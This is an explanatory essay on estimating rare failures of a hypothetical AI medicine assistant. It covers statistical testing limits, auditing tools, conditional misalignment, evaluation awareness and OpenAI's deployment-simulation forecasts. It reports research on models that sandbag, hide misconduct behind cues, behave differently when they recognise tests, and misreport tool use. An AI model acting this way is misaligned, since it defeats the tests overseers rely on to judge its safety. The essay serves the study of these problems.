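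The agent from *AuditBench* succeeded in 59% of runs when it could use the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that works on activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues themselves report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter may be ahead by only one percentage point. When the researchers questioned the models directly, 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least once.

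The adapter also worked in a case where reading the training data would probably fail. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, from examples that were either harmless or encrypted. A second program condensed each model's self-descriptions into five guesses, and one of the five was right in 57.8% of attempts. Their self-descriptions included complying with harmful requests but did not mention the cipher.

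A replica of Marks's model gave a more mixed result. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of its 52 known habits with the adapter and 2 without. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. Knowing the habits is useful, but an examiner needs to know the objective behind them to predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

False reports are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two models from the UK AI Security Institute that had learned sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that had other faults and did not sandbag. If 1 model in 20 sandbagged and an examiner took a single response from each, the correct and false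 reports would occur at these rates:

0.05 × 0.330 = 0.0165 and 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.150

Only about 10% of the reports would be true. Asking each model many times would help, since rates of 33.0% and 15.8% are easy to tell apart over hundreds of answers. But two sandbagging models are too few to show that the gap will hold for others. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that models with the adapter tend to claim behaviours from the adapter's training set.

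The adapter is also worse at revealing faults the base model already had. In a test with two behaviours, correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% of answers for one and from 26% to 10% for the other when the base model had the behaviour before the researchers made their copies. To use the method, an examiner needs the weights of both the base model and the finished one, which companies that sell access to a model don't usually share.

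### Estimating a rare output without waiting for it

The assistant might have a fault that it almost never shows. If it told one patient in a million to double her dose, 65,536 trial conversations would have about a 6% chance of including a case. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a developer could estimate such a probability with fewer runs than it takes to observe the event. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research.

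Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers, and made inputs by drawing each token at random from a fixed list, such as a list of tokens common in Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had established with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) runs. Each method they tested could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs.

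One approach is to search for inputs that trigger the event, then correct for how often the search draws them. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as the input would normally occur, each event that input triggers counts as a thousandth of an event. The search must find at least one triggering input for this to work.

Wu and Hilton took the other approach, which needs no trigger. They recorded the activations just before the model's last step on 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each one into two parts: the component along a direction that favours the target token, and the remainder. They then combined every component with every remainder to make 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the token. The result is accurate if the two parts vary independently, but they may not.

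Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and the input search was the most accurate. It also needs the weights, to work out which tokens make the target more likely. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that a developer would not have those probabilities. They report that the input search often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method tends to overestimate.

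Parulekar and Liu's own method moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of each stage. For example, six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method did better than the pairing method on two of the three models and about as well on the third. The pairing method could do better if underestimates counted as much worse. A clinic might well prefer the pairing method for that reason, since an unnecessary inspection is much less harmful than a missed fault that could kill someone.

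The Alignment Research Center has since asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing gets a better estimate by running the model on random inputs (sampling) or by analysing its structure. Its *Competing with sampling* conjectures that analysis can always at least match sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network that is not much longer than the network itself. In its example, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to measure this. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

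*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in a simple kind of network, mathematical analysis can estimate the average output more efficiently than testing random inputs. A single neuron of the common type, which turns negative totals into zero, illustrates the principle. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, while the formula requires no inputs.

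The team works through the whole network to the output, using the averages, correlations and finer details of the distribution of one layer's activations to calculate the same properties for the next. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling with the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

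Those networks were untrained, with random weights, so they are very different from a medicine assistant. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, treats the work on them as the one concrete result so far. It lists several things that are still missing, including a way to use the structure that training creates to improve estimates, a way to handle the inputs a deployed model really receives, and a mathematically precise function that scores outputs as good or bad. The Alignment Research Center's plan, which it sets out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, depends on all three, because it would train a model until the estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably small.

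The need for a precise function also hindered proofs about language models. Wu and Hilton suggest getting around it by having a second language model judge each output and defining the event as that judge answering yes. The estimate would then measure how often the judge answers yes, so it would leave out the fainting if the judge fails to detect it.

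## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

A developer who can't calculate a rare failure rate from the weights can test the medicine assistant on simulated patients and count the failures. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, failures are evidently uncommon, but they can still hurt hundreds of people at a million conversations a day.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate, the share of uses in which the assistant fails in a given way, such as not reporting a patient who has fainted. One test shows no failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all show none with probability (1 − p)^n. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests.

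To exclude a failure rate, the developer needs a run of clean tests that would be surprising if the rate were that high. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It also means that if n tests produce no failures, we can exclude failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

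After the 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million conversations a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, and an assistant at exactly that rate would still fail ten patients a day. Both rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero.

One failure in the 10,000 tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.047%. The developer will then want to repair the fault, but the repair may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be another long run without failures. This is even more true of a language model, because further training on one fault can change its behaviour on unrelated questions.

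The calculation also assumes that each kind of conversation appears about as often in the tests as in real use. Suppose one real conversation in 500 involves a patient who has fainted, but none of the test conversations do. The assistant could fail all of those patients, or 0.2% of real conversations, and still pass all 10,000 tests. Replaying recorded conversations brings tests closer to real use. The tests must also be independent, so 100 cases in 100 wordings each provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate cases.

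### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers faced this problem decades before anyone had to test a language model. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the acceptable chance of failure is between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Engineers call this level of reliability "ultra-high".

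Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, and a fault in its response to any of them could bring the aircraft down. Butler and Finelli also worked out the testing time for slower systems with the same requirement, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

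| How often the system receives an input | Expected testing time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |

The medicine assistant resembles the slower systems, since each patient may send it only a few messages a day and a computer can simulate many patients at once. But a developer who cares about the total number of patients harmed has to count the messages from all patients. Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. This is especially relevant to moral conduct, because a person or another model has to judge what the assistant did.

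Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less as testing continues. The faults that show up most often are found and removed first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

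Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of its reliability should give it a one-half chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failing would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. They conclude that better statistics can't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

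### Miles for a driverless car

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

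That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the test would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the best case for them is only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish the safety of driverless cars before their release, at least for deaths and injuries.

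Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo, a driverless taxi company with the same owner as Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million needed. However, at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but the death still counts here because the figure for human drivers also includes deaths they did not cause. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

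The evidence on injuries is much stronger, as Kalra and Paddock's calculations imply it should be. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, studied 50 million of the company's earlier miles and found an 81% reduction. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars without modern equipment, so part of the difference may come from automatic braking rather than better driving software.

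The standard can also change. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 250 million. Waymo collected most of this evidence by driving among the public, so a developer who wants to know the failure rate before release needs another source.

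### Adding evidence from the design

A developer can use Bayes' theorem to combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a proof about part of the system or the record of similar products. The developer bases a prior probability on that evidence and updates it as the results come in.

Suppose the medicine assistant is either sound, with a failure rate of one in a million, or faulty, with a rate of one in 10,000. A sound assistant passes 10,000 tests with probability 0.990 and a faulty one with probability 0.368. If the developer considers the two equally likely beforehand, the chance that an assistant which passed every test is faulty is:

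(0.5 × 0.368) / (0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.990) = 0.27

Better evidence from the design might reduce the prior probability of a fault to 10%. The same tests would then give more reassurance:

| Chance of a fault before testing | After 10,000 clean tests | After 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

In this example, the better design evidence is equivalent to about 22,000 clean tests, but the 10% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer who starts with no opinion about how well a method of building software works and then sees it succeed in all n uses. The probability that the next use succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes in a row to reach 90%.

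Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in every relevant way, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two programs are. The problem is at least as serious for language models, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that two training runs of the same model on the same data can turn out differently.

The tests also can't show that a sound assistant has a failure rate of one in a million. An assistant with a rate of one in 100,000 would pass 10,000 tests about 90% of the time, so the evidence for the lower rate has to come almost entirely from the design. In an extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who concludes from 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing must have thought this almost as likely before the test began.

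Another approach is to build a reliable system from parts that are easier to test. Suppose two language models read each patient's message and the assistant records a refusal if either of them detects one. If each model misses one refusal in 1,000, a few thousand tests can show this. If their misses are independent, both models will miss only one refusal in a million.

But the same messages are likely to be difficult for both models. Suppose 1% of refusals are indirect, like "I'll leave it for today, dear", and each model misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each still misses one refusal in 1,000 overall, but they both miss the same refusal once in every 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in experiments with separately written programs, where using several versions improved reliability,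 but by much less than independence would imply.

A safer course is to avoid needing such a reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which no one may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A station that needs better protection must have separate safety mechanisms. The clinic could have a nurse call every patient on a critical drug once a week, so that a missed report doesn't leave someone without help for long.

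### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean test alike, even though some may have come close to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take that closeness into account in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model picks its words partly at random, so a message that produces a safe answer once may have a small chance of producing a harmful one when sent again. They call this chance the message's elicitation probability.

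A developer can calculate it without waiting for a harmful answer to appear, because the probability of one particular answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. A single pass through the model is enough even if the result is one in a billion. The researchers' method then has four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of every message in the test set.
2. Turn each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
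3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of messages that score higher.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one message in 100,000, say, would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a flood that a river might reach once in a century. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns, and the researchers assume one called the Gumbel pattern. Under this assumption, −ln p for the worst message shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. In this example with invented numbers, it halves:

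| Number of messages | −ln p for the worst message | Chance that it produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 messages once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. According to the forecast, at least one message among 100,000 will probably produce the harmful answer about once in seven attempts.

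The total risk can also be high when each message is very unlikely to get a harmful answer. If a million patients each send a message with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. The researchers forecast this total risk too, using both the measured probabilities and the extended line.

To check the forecasts, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each one. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for as many as 90,000 others. The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the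 scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The main method underestimated the worst request's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It did better at forecasting how often requests would exceed a fixed danger level that no request in the test set had reached, though it was still typically off by a factor of six or seven.

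These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same harmful advice in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This experiment is more relevant to a medicine assistant, which could phrase advice to double a dose in many ways.

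Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions from a business using the model, such as to act as a health assistant, would make it choose actions that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. When no instruction in the test set had made the model favour such an action, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. But the model was answering invented multiple-choice questions, and they warn that it might behave differently in open-ended situations.

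The forecasts depend on real messages coming from the same source as the test messages, but people who want harmful answers may change their requests until something works. The largest extrapolation the researchers checked was about a thousandfold. A system tested 1,000 times and then used for a million conversations a day would reach that limit on the first day.

A forecast can also miss a rare failure that has a separate cause. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice only about one uncommon drug, which none of the test messages mention. The ten highest scores would come from messages about other drugs, so a line through them wouldn't reflect the fault. A low forecast therefore can't replace the clean tests that the rule of three requires, though a high one is still a good reason to investigate or delay a release.

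### What the tests cost

Running and marking 300,000 simulated conversations would cost $30,000 at ten cents each, which many developers could afford. But if the assistant also works as an agent that looks up records, contacts a pharmacy and waits for replies, each test involves many more steps. If each run cost $5, the same number of tests would cost $1.5 million, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would cost $15 million. The developer might have to pay again after every major change to the model.

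Human marking could cost even more. A nurse who spent two minutes on each of 300,000 conversations would need 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Another language model could mark them first, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of good conversations, the nurse would still have about 3,000 to read. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, only about three of the conversations would be real failures, and the model might miss them.

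Jones and colleagues' method can reduce the number of messages but not always the number of answers. Sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 messages produces a million answers. To save money, the researchers suggest abandoning messages that are unlikely to be among the ten worst.

The researchers also used forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget on automated attacks. An expensive model may write better attacks, but a cheap one can write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options differed in effect by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

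A developer can find faults much faster by choosing cases that are likely to provoke them. If only one conversation in 1,000 involves a patient who faints and then refuses her tablets, 10,000 ordinary tests will include about ten such patients. The developer would learn much more about these cases by writing 3,000 conversations with such patients. If the assistant handled them all correctly, the developer could use the rule of three to exclude a failure rate above one in 1,000 for these patients. Since they account for one conversation in 1,000, they would add at most one in a million to the overall failure rate. Establishing this with ordinary conversations would take about three million tests.

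For this calculation, the developer must know how common such patients are and write conversations typical of theirs. The result also gives no limit on how often other kinds of failure occur. If the developer searches for wording that makes the assistant fail, the share of tests that fail depends mainly on how hard the developer looked. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and miss common ones because the developer looked in the wrong place. Littlewood and Strigini similarly regard stress tests of software as a way to find faults rather than to measure reliability. A developer who found fifty failures this way could repair those faults but could not use them to estimate how many patients the assistant will fail.

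## How far test results carry over to real use

An AI medicine assistant could pass 300,000 simulated conversations and still fail real patients. The simulations may leave out the detail that triggers a fault, or the assistant may behave differently when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

### Misconduct that depends on a cue

Emergent misalignment is the broad misconduct that can follow fine-tuning on one narrow fault. A developer who finds it will probably train the model further on good examples. In April 2026, Betley, Evans and colleagues reported in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the misconduct without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to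 make a quick buck, and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

The team then added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the insecure-code examples. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate is still low, at about ten of the 2,400 answers the team collected (100 to each question from each of three trained models).

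The cue made much more difference when good and bad examples were mixed in the same round of training. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another experiment, the team trained it on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

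Anyone who had read the recipes might think of trying a fishing trip as a cue, but other cues are much harder to guess. The team trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers in the persona of Hitler, always with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, seven of the ten copies claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of replies. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back in some of these copies.

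Suppose a few of the nurses' conversations contain careless advice about doses, and all of these come from one clinic whose software puts a reference number above each message. Further training on good conversations might stop the assistant from giving careless advice in ordinary tests, but not when a message has a reference number. A developer who has kept the data and noticed the pattern can add reference numbers to the test messages, but someone testing the finished assistant from outside has no reason to try them.

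These experiments were small and used only supervised fine-tuning. Some training methods also weaken the effect. In one comparison, including written reasoning in the training examples helped cut DeepSeek-V3.1's misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. But *Conditional misalignment* cites a similar result from more realistic training at Anthropic. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. If the medicine assistant can contact doctors and pharmacies, its developer has to test it doing those things as well as talking about them.

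### Telling a test from real use

A test can include every relevant detail and still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, because this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change what the model does. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked 12 models questions about them, such as whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

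The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89; guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

The models' ratings partly reflected factors unrelated to testing. All the models rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those with other models, and which model was in the session explained 11% of the variation in ratings. The scores also measure how well a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, not whether it makes that assessment unprompted during a test.

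Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested may not be enough to show whether it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found a direction in each one's activations that separated test questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 test questions, a judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The internal signal was also almost no help in predicting which replies would contain such a sign, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this about as well.

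Some leading models mention tests so often that it disrupts the work of outside testers. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, saw so much of this in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The post also reports that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, which researchers discovered only by examining its internal states. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access to models' internal states, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely on outputs alone.

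### Whether recognition changes conduct

A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have edited models' reasoning to find out whether recognition matters. In one experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, they removed passages where a model had noted that it was in a test, and its covert misbehaviour increased. The misbehaviour decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because whatever led the model to write those passages remained after they were deleted.

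The talk also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which looks like evidence that awareness of tests was limiting its misbehaviour.

But steering might change the behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this in the open model QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, then held each neuron at its average level for the sentences that didn't mention a test. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests.

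But refusals also fell in replies where the model had never mentioned a test. The loss of remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from weakening a part of the same neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Some of the rest may come from a loss of test awareness that the model doesn't express, since the intervention also weakened an internal signal of that awareness. Steering experiments like the one on Sonnet may therefore overstate how much recognition itself matters.

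Other researchers have trained models to behave differently in tests than in real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model that learned to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests. Steering it with a direction taken from the model before this training made it behave in tests as it would in use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams worked with similar models and removed every remark about testing that they could detect. A gap between tests and real use remained, of 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because researchers deliberately trained these models to behave differently, the results show that a hidden difference is possible but not how common it is.

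Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness.

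Whether a test result carries over also depends on what makes the system suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the test environment. Suppose the assistant becomes suspicious when a patient says she is giving up a drug that is unsafe to stop suddenly. Real patients say this too, so the same suspicion would arise in use, and the test result can still carry over. If the assistant is suspicious because every simulated patient was born on 1 January, the developer may learn little from the test about how it will behave with real patients. The developer can remove such clues, but has to notice them first.

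### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to avoid artificial clues is to use messages that real people have sent. In June 2026 OpenAI published a study of deployment simulation, a method that replays recorded conversations with an unreleased model to estimate its failure rates in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

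1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the model already in use, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given kind of misconduct is the forecast for that kind.
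5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their 20 categories included hateful content, help with violent crime and false claims about what a tool had returned.

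The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and replaced them on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, but the final forecasts did not all precede the release. After seeing the results, the team found two errors in the figures it was comparing its forecasts with. Correcting them made its method look worse.

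These are five of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misconduct | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

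The first two forecasts were very accurate, and the third got the direction right but underestimated the change. The last two predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

### How much the forecasts add

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had provoked misconduct from earlier models. Across the three releases with forecasts, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7.

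That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where the prompts had produced no extremist answers from any of the models and so gave no prediction. When the team included the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misconduct are always more common than others. In the rates published for GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.88, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

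Similarly, the team's own forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better, over all 20 categories taken together, than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method is useful because a developer would most like to know about the large changes, but before release nobody knows which categories will have them.

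OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, but some errors were much larger. One forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents the result as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 20 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this error, like most of their largest ones, mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

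Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence on whether the third step finds new kinds of misconduct. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. One success with a fairly common fault is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many rarer faults the audit would miss.

The team also measured evaluation awareness by asking GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file with a particular name. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

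The team also searched for reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might want to see. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 62% of a set of tests for scheming.

Nearly equal rates show that GPT-5.2 was rarely suspicious of either source, but a more capable model might still tell the two apart. Li and colleagues found that replacing the last few replies in a conversation leaves traces of the model that wrote the earlier ones. OpenAI replayed conversations from its own earlier models, which probably limits this problem. An outside tester who used ChatGPT conversations to test another company's model would have more reason to worry.

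### What a replay leaves out

A developer can test a new model by replaying conversations with an earlier one, but the developer of an entirely new medicine assistant has none to replay. Even when an earlier version exists, patients may use a more capable one differently. For example, if the new version is the first that can read photographs of pill bottles, the old conversations won't include questions about such photographs.

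Each simulation also covers only one reply. Suppose the old assistant never asked why a patient had refused her tablet, so she never mentioned fainting. The replay ends with her refusal. If the new assistant asks why, the simulation stops before she can answer, and the developer doesn't learn what the assistant would do about the fainting. In early experiments with ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues did not find meaningful improvements from simulating several turns, but ChatGPT conversations may depend less on what the assistant asks.

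Tools that change the outside world are even harder to simulate. A developer can't let an unreleased assistant send real orders to a pharmacy, because a wrong order is the kind of harm the simulation is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%.

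Few developers have such complete records. Testers can also use a copy of a code repository to see exactly what a command would have done, but they can't tell from a copy of a pharmacy's database whether a pharmacist would have noticed a wrong dose.
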